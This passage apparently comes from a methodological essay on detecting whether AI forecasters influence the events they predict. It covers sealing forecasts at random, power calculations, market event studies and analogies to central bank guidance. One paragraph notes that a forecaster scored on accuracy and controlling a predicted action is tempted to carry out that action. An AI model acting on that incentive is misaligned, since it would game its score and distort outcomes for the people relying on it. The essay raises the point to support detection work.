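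The Bank of Canada withdrew the commitment in April 2010, when core inflation was somewhat higher than it had projected, and raised the rate in June. The rate had stayed at 0.25% for almost the whole period, so the announcement was nearly right as a forecast, but its accuracy isn't evidence of foresight because the Bank sets the rate.

### What an announcement adds

It is unclear why a central bank's announcement should matter if everyone already knows what the bank will do. *Forward Guidance* (Bassetto, 2019) models this as a game between a central bank and the public. In each round, the bank may send a message, households form expectations about inflation, and the bank then chooses the inflation rate. The message does not restrict its choice. The bank is always tempted to create more inflation than households expect, because the surprise would raise output.

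In one of Bassetto's examples, the bank would like 2% inflation and output 1% above its normal level. If it announces 2% every time, households might believe it until it first breaks its word, and then expect inflation of over 40% for ever. That threat is bad enough to make the bank deliver 2%. Without the announcements, households can still expect 2% until the bank first delivers something else, and then expect over 40% for ever. The bank faces the same temptation and punishment, so it still delivers 2%.

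Bassetto proves this in general for a bank that knows nothing the public doesn't know. In equilibrium, the bank can achieve without announcements anything it can achieve with them. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.) The bank's credibility still matters, but it can rest on actions alone. Duarte (2019), in *Comment on "Forward guidance"*, adds that a lower limit on interest rates, like the one central banks had reached in 2009, does not change the main conclusions.

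Announcements become useful once the bank has private information. In another example, its preferred inflation rate is 1.5%, 1.75% or 2.5%, and only the bank knows which. How much it can credibly reveal depends on how much it cares about the future. If it weights next period's losses at least about 16% as heavily as today's, it tells the whole truth in the best equilibrium. At around 15%, it can credibly reveal only whether its preferred rate is 2.5%, and below 14.5% its announcements carry no information.

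Promises and information are therefore harder to separate than the names Delphic and Odyssean suggest. A promise can change expectations by revealing the announcer's plans. Bassetto argues that if the bank's private information is about the economy, it does better to describe the economy than to announce a policy and leave people to infer the information. An evaluator who sees people react to a forecast should ask whether they learned something about the world or about what the forecaster, or someone behind it, is going to do.

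The proof establishes what is possible in equilibrium, but not how people settle on one equilibrium among many. Players in the game also see a shared random signal, which they can use to coordinate without a message. Outside the game, the announcement itself may be that signal.

### Coordination through public signals

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, describe people who want to act correctly but also to act like everyone else. An investor, for example, wants to know what a share is worth and also what other investors will pay for it. Each person chooses

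action = (1 − r) × own estimate of the truth + r × own estimate of the average action,

where r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much it matters to match the others. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. If a is the precision of the public signal (1 divided by the variance of its error) and b is the precision of the private signals, then in equilibrium

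weight on the public signal = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose the two signals are equally precise. People who care only about the truth (r = 0) give the public signal a weight of 50%. The weight rises to 67% at r = 0.5 and to 83% at r = 0.8, although the signal is no more accurate. This is rational because everyone knows that the others have seen the public signal, so it is a better guide to their behaviour than a private signal. Earlier economists had shown that even a signal with no information about the economy can coordinate people in this way.

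*Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020) reports a laboratory test of a version of this game. Participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts, except when their private information was much more precise than the public signal. A forecaster may therefore have less power to coordinate real experts than the formula implies.

In the model, the public signal changes people's average action but not the underlying truth. Coordination can therefore change the outcome being forecast only if that outcome depends on what many people do, as a share price or a bank run does.

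### Three routes for an AI forecaster

An AI's forecast can change an outcome by revealing information (an *information effect*), committing someone to an action (a *commitment effect*), or changing what readers expect other readers to do (a *coordination effect*).

**Information.** Suppose a forecaster combines aircraft lease filings with job advertisements for pilots and gives a regional airline a 70% chance of cancelling its winter timetable. The manager of the airline's main airport, who had thought the airline was healthy, now offers its gates to a rival, and the airline cancels because it has lost them. The forecaster used no secret evidence, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that the Federal Reserve's advantage over the public may also come from processing data well, without needing private data. If information is the cause, the least informed readers should react most, and someone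 who had already studied the filings should hardly react. Readers should also change their beliefs about related matters, so the manager should become more pessimistic about the airline's summer flights.

**Commitment.** An investment fund announces that it will back any start-up to which a forecaster gives at least a 60% chance of surviving for two years. When a start-up gets 61%, suppliers immediately offer it credit because they know the fund will back it. The typical sign of this mechanism is a jump in support at the threshold. Start-ups at 59% and 61% otherwise have almost the same prospects, but only the one at 61% gets money and credit. The rule may also appear in a contract, a policy document or an automated system's code.

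**Coordination.** Makers of electric lorries have to choose between two charging plugs, and each wants the one that the others will choose. A forecaster publishes an 80% chance that plug A will become the standard. A manufacturer whose engineers have good evidence for plug B may still switch to A, because it expects its competitors to follow the forecast. In this case even well-informed readers react, and they react more strongly when the forecast has a larger audience. The manufacturer's internal documents are likely to contain more about what competitors will do than about which plug is better.

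The routes also differ in what would stop the reaction:

| If this changed | Information effect | Commitment effect | Coordination effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers had already drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| The fund cancelled its rule | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Each reader got the forecast privately and thought nobody else had it | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

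Real cases are rarely this simple. A published forecast that a bank will fail may all at once tell depositors something new, trigger a clause in a loan contract and make each depositor fear that the others will withdraw their money. A reaction soon after publication may also have nothing to do with the forecast, if the forecaster and its readers received the same news at the same time.

The same route can make a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on how readers respond. If a water authority must release its reserves whenever the forecast chance of a shortage passes 60%, a forecast above that level makes the shortage less likely. For each route, the evaluator should write down who reads the forecast, what they control, and what they would do at 40% and at 70%. These answers roughly sketch the response function R(p). If no reader can affect the event, as with most tournament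 questions, the function is flat and there is no influence to test for.

### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Unlike a central bank, which controls the interest rate it makes promises about, an AI forecaster usually controls only its output. However it is worded, the forecast "this merger will go through" cannot be a commitment if neither the forecaster nor anyone who follows it has a say in the merger. A commitment effect requires someone who will act because of the forecast in a way that affects the outcome. This may be the forecaster itself, if it can trade or place orders, or its operator, or a customer with a rule like the fund's. Establishing a commitment effect therefore requires evidence about trades and other actions. Readers may also react to a commitment that does not exist, for instance because they wrongly believe that a large fund trades on every forecast.

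A forecaster that is rewarded for accuracy and controls an action it has predicted has an incentive to carry out that action, because doing so improves its score. A central bank that has promised low rates, by contrast, is tempted to break its promise once the economy recovers.

A forecaster can also change outcomes without making any commitments. In the airport example, an honest forecast had an effect without a promise or a large audience, because one reader, the manager, had enough power to act on it. In monetary economics, purely Delphic guidance, which forecasts without committing, can do harm. *Private News and Monetary Policy* finds that in a simple model it leaves people worse off by making inflation and output more variable, while in more elaborate models it can help or harm. Better public information can also do damage in Morris and Shin's model, though their formula implies that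 this happens only when people's private information is more than eight times as precise as the public signal.

A central bank speaks to everyone at once, while many AI forecasters sell forecasts to customers separately. Selling separately should weaken coordination, since customers can't be sure what others have read. But customers of the same system receive the same errors, and Morris and Shin report that people still overreact in a similar way when their signals share errors. Selling forecasts privately therefore does not rule out a coordination effect.

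## Withhold or vary forecasts at random

The most direct way to find out whether a forecaster influences events is to keep a random selection of its forecasts secret and see whether the events they cover turn out differently from the rest.

### The procedure

1. Write down the questions, their deadlines, the rules for settling them and the planned analysis before the forecaster answers anything.
2. Get a forecast for every question and record it with a timestamp. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe forecasts that went into a public archive as soon as the team had produced them. A sealed forecast can't go into a public archive, but the evaluator can publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone can later check that the file matches the code. The file should also contain a long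 random string, or a curious reader could find the forecast by computing the code for every percentage from 0 to 100.
3. Only then assign each question at random to be published or sealed. A forecaster that knew the assignment in advance might report different numbers in the two groups.
4. Publish one group in the usual way, and keep the other from everyone who could act on it, including the operator's own traders.
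5. Have someone who doesn't know the assignment settle the questions. Then compare how often the events happened in each group, and the average loss in each group.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 400 mergers a probability of 0.80, and the evaluator seals half of the forecasts. In the earlier example where shareholders react to the forecast, about 156 of the 200 mergers with published forecasts go through, but only about 120 of the 200 with sealed forecasts. Where shareholders don't react, about 156 go through in both groups. The evaluator can also use the sealed cases to train a forecaster that should not be rewarded for its influence.

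The evaluator needs both comparisons because either one alone can fail to show influence. Suppose publication makes events with an 80% forecast 10 points more likely and events with a 20% forecast 10 points less likely. If the forecaster makes equally many forecasts of each kind, the overall frequency of events stays the same, but the average Brier loss falls by 0.06. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so only the frequencies can reveal its influence.

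### How many questions it takes

The usual formula for comparing two groups is

questions per group = 2 × v × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the shift in probability that the evaluator wants to detect and v is the variance of a single outcome, which is 0.25 for an event with a probability near 50%. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning that a forecaster with no influence has a 5% chance of appearing to have some. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d.

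| Shift in probability | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |

These numbers are large by the standards of forecasting tournaments. The spring 2026 comparison between Metaculus's bots and its professionals used 99 questions. An evaluator who split that many questions into two groups could reliably detect only shifts of about 28 points or more.

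The evaluator can reduce the number of questions needed by subtracting the recorded forecast from each outcome and comparing the groups' average differences instead of their raw outcomes. If the forecasts have a Brier loss of about 0.10, close to that of the best systems on ForecastBench, then v falls from 0.25 to about 0.10, and detecting a 5-point shift takes about 630 questions per group.

Choosing the right questions can help much more. An average shift of 5 points might mean that publication moves one event in ten by 50 points and has no effect on the rest. An evaluator who could identify the susceptible events in advance would need fewer than 20 per group, and so has good reason to work out who reads each forecast, and what they control, before running the experiment. At $8 a forecast, 3,140 forecasts would cost about $25,000, so finding enough questions where the forecast's readers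 can affect the outcome is likely to be harder than paying for the forecasts.

### Rare and large events

If publishing a forecast doubles the probability that a bank fails within a year, from 1% to 2%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 banks per group to detect the effect. If the probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the evaluator needs about 23,500 per group.

Large events also tend to come one at a time. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to evaluate forecasts of them empirically. Random sealing doesn't solve this problem, because a forecaster that tossed a coin before each American presidential election to decide whether to publish would have only five data points after twenty years.

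Dividing the audience doesn't help if everyone shares the same outcome. Aitken and colleagues illustrate this with a regional flood. Suppose an experiment sends half the farmers in a region a forecast of an 80% chance of flooding, and no flood comes. The experiment compares farmers who paid for precautions with farmers who didn't, in a year when the precautions turned out to be useless. Including more farmers would only make the estimate for that one year more precise. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment over many years and regions to learn what such forecasts are worth on average.

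For this reason, Aitken and colleagues recommend measuring decisions. A harvest depends on much besides the farmer's choices, so a forecast's effect on the choice of seed is easier to detect than its effect on the harvest. They prove that if researchers can observe all the relevant decisions, any test based on farmers' payoffs has a counterpart based on their decisions that is at least as reliable. An evaluator of bank forecasts could similarly measure withdrawals instead of failures, since withdrawals happen at every bank. A rise in withdrawals would show that depositors react to the forecast, but the evaluator would still have to work out whether the reaction is strong enough to make a bank fail.

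### Delayed, partial and altered releases

Permanently sealing a forecast is hard to defend when publishing it would help people avoid harm. Nobody should withhold a credible flood warning to measure its influence, so evaluators of flood warnings can only use accidental gaps in past records. But publishing a forecast can also do harm, for instance by starting a bank run, so sealing is not always the riskier choice.

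A milder variant is to delay publication by a random period. The evaluator might publish a random half of the forecasts in January and the rest in April. This measures only the effect of the extra three months. If readers still have time to react fully in April, the two groups will have the same outcomes even though the forecasts are influential. A delay therefore works best if people have to make their decisions before it ends. Delaying a forecast of next year's car sales does little harm, but a flood warning may lose its value within hours.

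Publishing forecasts to only some regions or users suits outcomes that differ from place to place. If whole regions are selected, the sample size is the number of regions, however many people receive the forecasts. In 2025, an Indian government programme sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts covered 28 squares, each measuring two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. If the government had chosen those squares at random to compare them with others, it would have had 28 treated units, not 38 million. Random selection is easiest to justify when the forecaster can't reach everyone at once. It is harder to justify in financial markets, where customers who get the forecast can profit at the expense of those who don't.

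The evaluator can also publish every forecast but add a small random amount to each number. In the merger example, the response function was R(p) = 0.30 + 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes 0.80 for half of the mergers and 0.70 for the others, the probabilities become 0.78 and 0.72, and the evaluator needs about 810 mergers per group to detect the difference. With 0.77 and 0.73, the difference shrinks to 2.4 percentage points, and the evaluator needs about 5,100 per group. This design estimates the slope of R, which is how much events respond to small changes in the forecast. It can miss a reaction that depends on a threshold. If a fund backs every start-up with a forecast of at least 60%, raising a forecast from 75% to 78% won't affect its decision.

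Altering the numbers is ethically difficult because the published figure is no longer the forecaster's best estimate. The operator should at least tell readers that each number contains a random error of up to, say, 3 points, and should not use the method for medical decisions or emergency warnings.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report a related experiment, which they preregistered and ran with an ethics board's approval. They placed random bets in 817 markets on the platform Manifold to shift the displayed probabilities, then watched whether other traders reversed the shifts. The shifts faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. They persisted less in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. The experiment tracked prices, so it is evidence that an arbitrary change to a published probability can persist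 in other people's forecasts, but not that it can change the event.

### Search rankings and performative power

Outsiders can sometimes run a randomised experiment without the operator's cooperation. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this with search engines in *An engine not a camera*, to learn how strongly the order of results affects what people click. They started from the European Commission's case against Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

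Researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it chose an arrangement at random, such as leaving the page alone, swapping two results, or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks when it stayed in first place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. When it swapped with the third, its share fell by 27 points.

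A ranking resembles a forecast of which result users will want most. In every arrangement the researchers tried, the top result got the most clicks on average, so the ranking partly fulfilled itself. But Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there. Google's ranking therefore contained information about what users wanted and also influenced what they chose. Using only clicks on the unmodified page, the researchers could not have separated these two effects.

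The researchers personally contacted people they knew to be trustworthy, so the participants may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported that moving a result down two places had a similar effect in Britain.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, provide a general measure for such effects. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change that it could cause in people's behaviour through any action available to it:

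performative power = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, z_f(u) describes what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and E stands for the expected value. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action achieves the largest change.)

The effect of any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, which is the maximum effect over all actions. If the outcome is whether a user clicks on Google's first result, the effect of moving that result down two places shows that Google's power is at least 0.27. Google could do more, for example by removing the result from the page, which would reduce its click rate from 43% to zero. The measured effect can also understate performative power because it is an average. If the same change makes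 some people click and others stop clicking, their reactions cancel out in the average, but both count towards performative power.

If publishing the forecasts shifts outcomes by 5 percentage points in an experiment, the forecaster's performative power is at least 0.05. The power could be large even if an experiment finds no shift, because a different forecast or a larger audience might have had an effect. An upper bound on the power would be useful because Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can lower its loss by at most 4 × L × power by taking its own influence into account, where L measures how quickly the loss changes as people's behaviour changes. For the Brier loss on yes-or-no events, L is at most 1, so a forecaster with a power of 0.01 could gain at most 0.04. But an evaluator who only wants to explain an existing track record doesn't need to know the full power, since sealing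 directly estimates the effect of the forecasts that the forecaster actually makes.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections suit such experiments because a forecast might discourage people from voting by convincing them that the race is already decided. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race, giving either the candidate's expected share of the vote, the probability of winning, or both. The two formats carried essentially the same information, since with ordinary polling errors an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. But people who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%. About 9% of those who saw only a probability seem to have mistaken it for a share of the vote.

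The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game over five rounds. Players started with $15, belonged to one of two teams, and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both drawn at random. A probability 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a probability 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

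Lower turnout doesn't change who wins if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that forecasts affected turnout differently for teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. They suspect that real forecasts discouraged Democrats more than Republicans in 2016, because the websites that published them had left-leaning audiences, but they did not test this in the game.

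Experiments in real elections have had mixed results. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters polls that indicated either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but did not change their turnout. A much larger follow-up during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little relationship between these beliefs and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's beliefs. Westwood and colleagues note that some experiments that found no effect used postcards, which people may never have read, and that telephone calls about a close race did raise turnout among those who answered.

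Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) report a positive effect in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* and criticise the design of some earlier experiments. Those experiments compared a message about a close race with a message about something else, so the difference in turnout might have come from the wording. To measure the effect of a forecaster's number, an evaluator should therefore keep the text, charts and alerts the same in both groups and vary only the number. Recording how many people saw the forecast also lets the evaluator distinguish a forecast that nobody read from one that readers ignored.

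The game is good evidence that probabilities can affect the decision to vote when voting has a cost. Whether they do so in real elections is uncertain, and none of these experiments shows that a forecast changed who won.

### AI predictions and human decisions

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments that used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, to measure how AI predictions affect people's decisions. Participants could take a guaranteed dollar and a second reward, or only the second reward, whose value depended on an earlier prediction of their choice. Telling participants that the prediction came from an AI rather than a random mechanism multiplied their odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect, so the reaction is not unique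 to AI.

Sealing a forecast hides the number but may not hide the fact that a forecast exists, and knowing that it exists can change behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, people choose without knowing what the predictor expects, so their behaviour changes because they believe someone has predicted it. Similarly, a company that knows an AI forecaster has assessed its risk of bankruptcy might cut its spending even if it never sees the number. This reaction would occur in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. The effect may well be weaker outside the Newcomb experiment, because people's rewards seldom depend directly on a prediction, but the evaluator should still keep the list of questions private where possible.

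*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment closer to professional forecasting. Participants play city managers who make a forecast from the information on a card, can receive advice, and then submit a final forecast. The advice is labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. In one part of the game, participants see advice from one or two sources, so the researchers can measure how people weigh a forecaster's advice when they also have a rival's.

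None of these experiments randomly sealed the predictions of a working AI forecaster and then compared the events that followed.

### Leaks, rivals and spillovers

Leaks make the forecaster look less influential than it is. If a fifth of the sealed forecasts leak and have their full effect, a true shift of 10 points will look like 8, and the evaluator will need about 610 questions per group instead of 390 to detect it. Questions whose forecasts leak should still be analyzed as part of the sealed group. Journalists are more likely to obtain and print a startling forecast than a dull one, so removing those questions would leave the sealed group with a smaller share of startling forecasts than the published group.

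Sealed forecasts can leak in ways that are hard to notice. If the operator trades on one, the market price reveals some of its information to everyone else. If a forecasting service randomized again with every request, customers could obtain a sealed forecast by asking again. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made their extension store each participant's assignment because otherwise someone who reloaded the page might have seen a different arrangement.

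A rival forecaster can make the experiment uninformative by publishing the same number. Suppose two AI systems, perhaps built on the same language model, both give a bank a 70% chance of failing. If one forecast is sealed, depositors still read the other, and the bank is in just as much trouble. The experiment then finds no influence, even though depositors would have stayed calm if neither forecast had been published. Hardt and colleagues find a similar result in a model of competition, where two firms that offer perfect substitutes can each have no performative power. The experiment measures what one forecaster adds to the forecasts already available. To measure their joint influence, the forecasters would have to agree to seal their forecasts on the same questions.

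Spillovers occur when publishing a forecast on one question affects the outcome of another. Suppose an aid agency with a fixed budget reads a published forecast of famine in one district and moves food there from a district whose forecast is sealed. If famine becomes 5 points less likely in the first district and 5 points more likely in the second, the experiment finds a difference of 10 points, although the total number of famines is unchanged. Spillovers can also hide influence. If a published forecast that one airline will fail frightens the lenders of all airlines, those with sealed forecasts also become more likely to fail, and the difference between the published and sealed groups shrinks.

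The usual remedy is to assign related questions as a cluster, so that the evaluator either seals or publishes all the forecasts about airlines, for example. This takes more questions, because outcomes within a cluster tend to resemble each other. If each cluster has m questions whose outcomes have a correlation of r, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 4,400 questions per group instead of 1,570.

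## Measure reactions in a short window around publication

If people bet on the event, or trade shares whose value depends on it, an evaluator can watch the price in the minutes around publication. Little else usually happens in half an hour, so if the price jumps just after a forecast appears, the forecast probably caused it. Economists call this *high-frequency identification* and use it mainly to measure how markets react to central banks. An evaluator can learn something this way much sooner than by sealing forecasts at random, which requires the operator's cooperation and often hundreds of questions.

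Longer periods leave too many explanations open. If the US Federal Reserve cuts its interest rate in a month when bond yields fall, the cut may have lowered the yields, the Fed may have reacted to the yields, or both may have reacted to a bad employment report. The same problem arises when an AI forecaster and the market both raise their odds on a merger in the same week.

### Only the surprise should move the price

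Traders who expect a rate cut buy bonds before it comes, so prices hardly move when it arrives. Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, therefore split each change in the Fed's target rate into an expected part and a surprise. The split relies on federal funds futures, contracts that pay out according to the average overnight interest rate over a calendar month. If the month has m days and the change comes on day t,

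surprise = m / (m − t) × one-day change in the futures rate.

The factor m / (m − t) adjusts for the days already passed. A cut on day 10 of a 30-day month can affect only 20 of the 30 days in the average. If the futures rate falls by 10 basis points, the surprise is therefore 15 basis points. If the Fed cut by 25, traders had expected 10.

Kuttner applied this to 42 changes in the target between 1989 and 2000. Per percentage point of change, yields on US government debt moved by this many basis points on the day:

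| Debt maturing in | Whole change | Expected part | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 | 12 | 50 |
| 5 years | 10 | −6 | 48 |
| 30 years | 0 | −8 | 19 |

The response of five- and thirty-year yields to the expected part of a rate change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who looked only at whole rate changes, without separating out the expected part, would have concluded that the Fed had no effect on thirty-year yields.

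The short-window method can understate the influence of an AI forecaster that publishes every week. It measures only the effect of whatever was unexpected in the latest forecast and misses any influence that readers had already built into the price.

### Half-hour windows and two kinds of news

Kuttner's one-day window is too long if other news arrives on the same day. At 8:30 on 4 September 1992, the US government released a very weak employment report, and traders immediately began to expect a rate cut. The Fed's cut became known at 11:30. The surprise was 22 basis points when measured over the whole day. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured it from ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after and got zero, because traders already expected the cut.

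They did this for every announcement from 1990 to 2004, and repeated it with a one-hour window, from 15 minutes before to 45 minutes after. Narrowing the window from a day to half an hour raised the share of stock price variation that the surprises could explain from 12% to 36%.

The narrow window also revealed reactions to the Fed's wording, separate from any change in the current interest rate. On 28 January 2004, the Fed left its rate unchanged, as expected, but dropped a phrase about keeping policy loose for "a considerable period". Five-year yields rose 25 basis points within half an hour.

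To find out how common this was, Gürkaynak and colleagues recorded how five futures rates covering the next year moved around each announcement, and tested how many separate factors they needed to explain the movements. They needed two, which Campbell and colleagues report explain more than 90% of the variation in the futures. Gürkaynak and colleagues then rotated the two factors statistically so that only one, the *target factor*, affects the current month's rate. The other, the *path factor*, affects only the rates traders expect after that month, and mostly reflects the Fed's statements. It accounts for about nine tenths of the explainable movement in ten-year yields.

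An AI forecaster's written reasons can also move prices when its number does not. Suppose everyone expects it to give a merger a 60% chance of going through, and it does, but it adds that the regulator has become more lenient towards the whole industry. The price for this merger may not change, while the prices for three other mergers in the industry rise. An evaluator who tracked only the forecaster's number would record no surprise and miss the reaction, so it helps to follow a few related prices too.

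Traders also take longer to absorb reasons than numbers. Half-hour readings account for 98% of the variation in one-hour readings for the target factor, but 83% for the path factor.

### A short window is not enough

Prices react to other news even within half an hour. If they didn't, they would never react to it at all, since a trading day is just a series of half-hours. Casini and McCloskey (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies*, use this argument to show that a narrow window does not by itself identify a causal effect. The surprise must also be much larger than the other influences on the price within the window. (They also assume that the effect of a surprise doesn't depend on those other influences.)

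A simple calculation shows why. If other news is correlated with the surprise, the estimated reaction per point of surprise is off by

correlation × (typical price move from other news / typical surprise),

where "typical" means one standard deviation. Suppose the forecaster's surprises are typically 10 points and their correlation with other news is 0.3. If other news typically moves the price by 3 points in half an hour, the estimate is too high by 0.09. If it moves the price by 10 points in a day, a one-day window gives an estimate that is too high by 0.3.

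An AI forecaster's skill can create this correlation. When a good forecaster gives a merger higher odds than the market does, it will often be right, so good news about the merger will tend to follow publication even if nobody reads the forecast. Over a month, that news would move the price towards the forecast, and the forecast would seem to have caused the move. Very little of that news arrives within half an hour of publication.

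### A procedure for an AI forecaster

1. Choose the release times in advance, away from scheduled news such as court rulings and company results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, find that errors in such studies are particularly severe when markets are volatile and when the timing of events depends on market conditions. An operator who publishes whenever the news is exciting creates both problems.
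2. Have the system finish its forecast a few hours before the release, and lock it. News that breaks inside the window then can't have affected the forecast.
3. Just before the release, record what the audience expects the system to publish.
4. Subtract that expectation from the published forecast to get the surprise.
5. Record the price ten minutes before the release and twenty minutes after it, then again after an hour, a day and a week.
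6. Do the same in placebo windows, which have the same length and time of day but no release.

The third step is the hardest, because there are no futures prices to show what traders expect an AI to publish. The market price of the event is an imperfect substitute. Traders may think a merger has a 50% chance and still expect the system to publish 60%, because its forecasts have been higher than theirs all year. Economists who study the release of employment or inflation figures also lack futures, so they use surveys of professional forecasters. An evaluator could ask the system's regular readers what they expect the next forecast to be, or predict it from earlier forecasts and the current price.

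Suppose the audience expects the AI to forecast 50%, the AI publishes 60%, and the market price moves from 50 to 54. The surprise is 10 points and the reaction is 4, so the *pass-through* is 4/10 = 0.4. If the audience had expected 58%, the surprise would be 2 points and the pass-through would be 4/2 = 2. A pass-through that high suggests that the evaluator measured the expectation badly or that something else moved the price.

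If no prediction market covers the event, a share price may work instead. Suppose a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company whose shares would be worth $40 without the deal. A price of $45 implies a 50% chance that the deal goes through, and $45.40 implies 54%.

A single release provides little evidence. Suppose a typical surprise is 10 points and the price typically moves by 3 points in placebo windows. A 4-point move after one release is then not unusual, and the 95% confidence interval for the pass-through runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. With 25 releases, an estimate of 0.4 has an interval of about 0.28 to 0.52. Detecting a pass-through of 0.1 with the usual 80% power takes about 70 releases, far fewer than the 390 questions per group that an experiment needs to detect a 10-point shift in outcomes. Studying prices takes fewer observations because each price gives a fairly precise reading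 of what traders believe, while an outcome is only a yes or no.

The most useful placebo windows fall after the system locks its forecast and before the operator publishes it. If the price moves towards the forecast during that time, traders are reacting to a leak or to information the forecaster also had. Only the extra movement after publication is a reaction to the release.

### How to read the pass-through

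Well-informed readers should react less. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) gives a formula for the weight that a rational forecaster puts on an additional estimate of some quantity, when all errors follow a normal distribution:

weight = P / (P + ν).

P is the variance left after the forecaster has studied the public data, and ν is the error variance of the new estimate. The formula is only approximate for probabilities, but a pass-through of 0.4 would mean that traders treat the AI's forecast as having 1.5 times the error variance of their own. A low pass-through can therefore mean that traders know a lot or that they distrust the system.

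People may distrust a forecast because it comes from an AI. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who were paid according to their answers. Participants changed their expectations of investment returns after seeing an analyst's forecast, but they changed them less if the analyst had used AI, and they found those forecasts less credible. Attitudes may well have shifted since 2024, as AI systems have improved a great deal.

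If some readers are AI systems, an evaluator can measure their reactions directly. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* describes an experiment in which an AI is given a company's accounts and then told that an independent research group expects good results. A second prompt is identical except that the group expects bad results. The difference between the AI's two answers shows how much the group's view affects its answer. An evaluator could run the same test with the forecaster's number in place of the research group's estimate.

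### From beliefs to events

Prices reflect what traders believe, and a change in their beliefs need not change the event. Weather forecasts are a clear example because they cannot affect the weather. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) examines bets on the daily high in seven American cities and finds that prices do not jump when the National Weather Service publishes its forecast. Between releases, the public forecast moves towards the market about four times as far as the market moves towards the forecast. Traders seem to know most of what the forecast contains before it is published. If prices had jumped, that would have been evidence that traders trusted the forecast, but not that the forecast influenced the weather.

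To measure a forecast's influence on an event, an evaluator also has to measure how the change in beliefs alters behaviour and how that behaviour alters the event. Suppose an AI publishes a probability of a bank failing that is 10 points higher than readers expected, and the market's estimate rises by 4 points. The bank's records show that depositors withdraw an extra 0.5% of their money after rises of this size. If each 1% of withdrawals raises the chance of failure by 1 point, the forecast has made failure half a point more likely, a much smaller effect than the 4-point rise in the market's estimate.

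Each link adds uncertainty, and the last one usually depends on a model of the bank, because few banks fail. The calculation also leaves out people who act on the forecast without trading. For example, an airport manager who reads that an airline is in trouble can give its gates to other airlines before any price moves. A pass-through of zero therefore doesn't rule out influence if the forecaster's most powerful readers are not traders.

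### Leaks, thin markets and copying

**Leaks and old expectations.** Suppose readers expected 50% a week ago. The day before the release, a rumour leads them to expect 55%, and the price rises from 50 to 52. The AI then publishes 60%, and the price rises to 54. The pass-through is 2/5 = 0.4 if the surprise is measured from the latest expectation, but 2/10 = 0.2 if it is measured from last week's survey. Casini and McCloskey conclude that small leaks do little damage as long as most of the news comes out at release.

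A surprise should not be predictable from public information. If last week's headlines predict it, either the measure of what the audience expected is wrong or the audience was slow to notice the news. *The Fed's Response to Economic News Explains the "Fed Information Effect"* (Bauer and Swanson, 2020) makes a similar criticism of studies that compare half-hour surprises with month-long revisions of economic forecasts, some of which go in an unexpected direction. An evaluator should check whether earlier news or price changes predict the surprises and, if they do, correct the measure of expectations.

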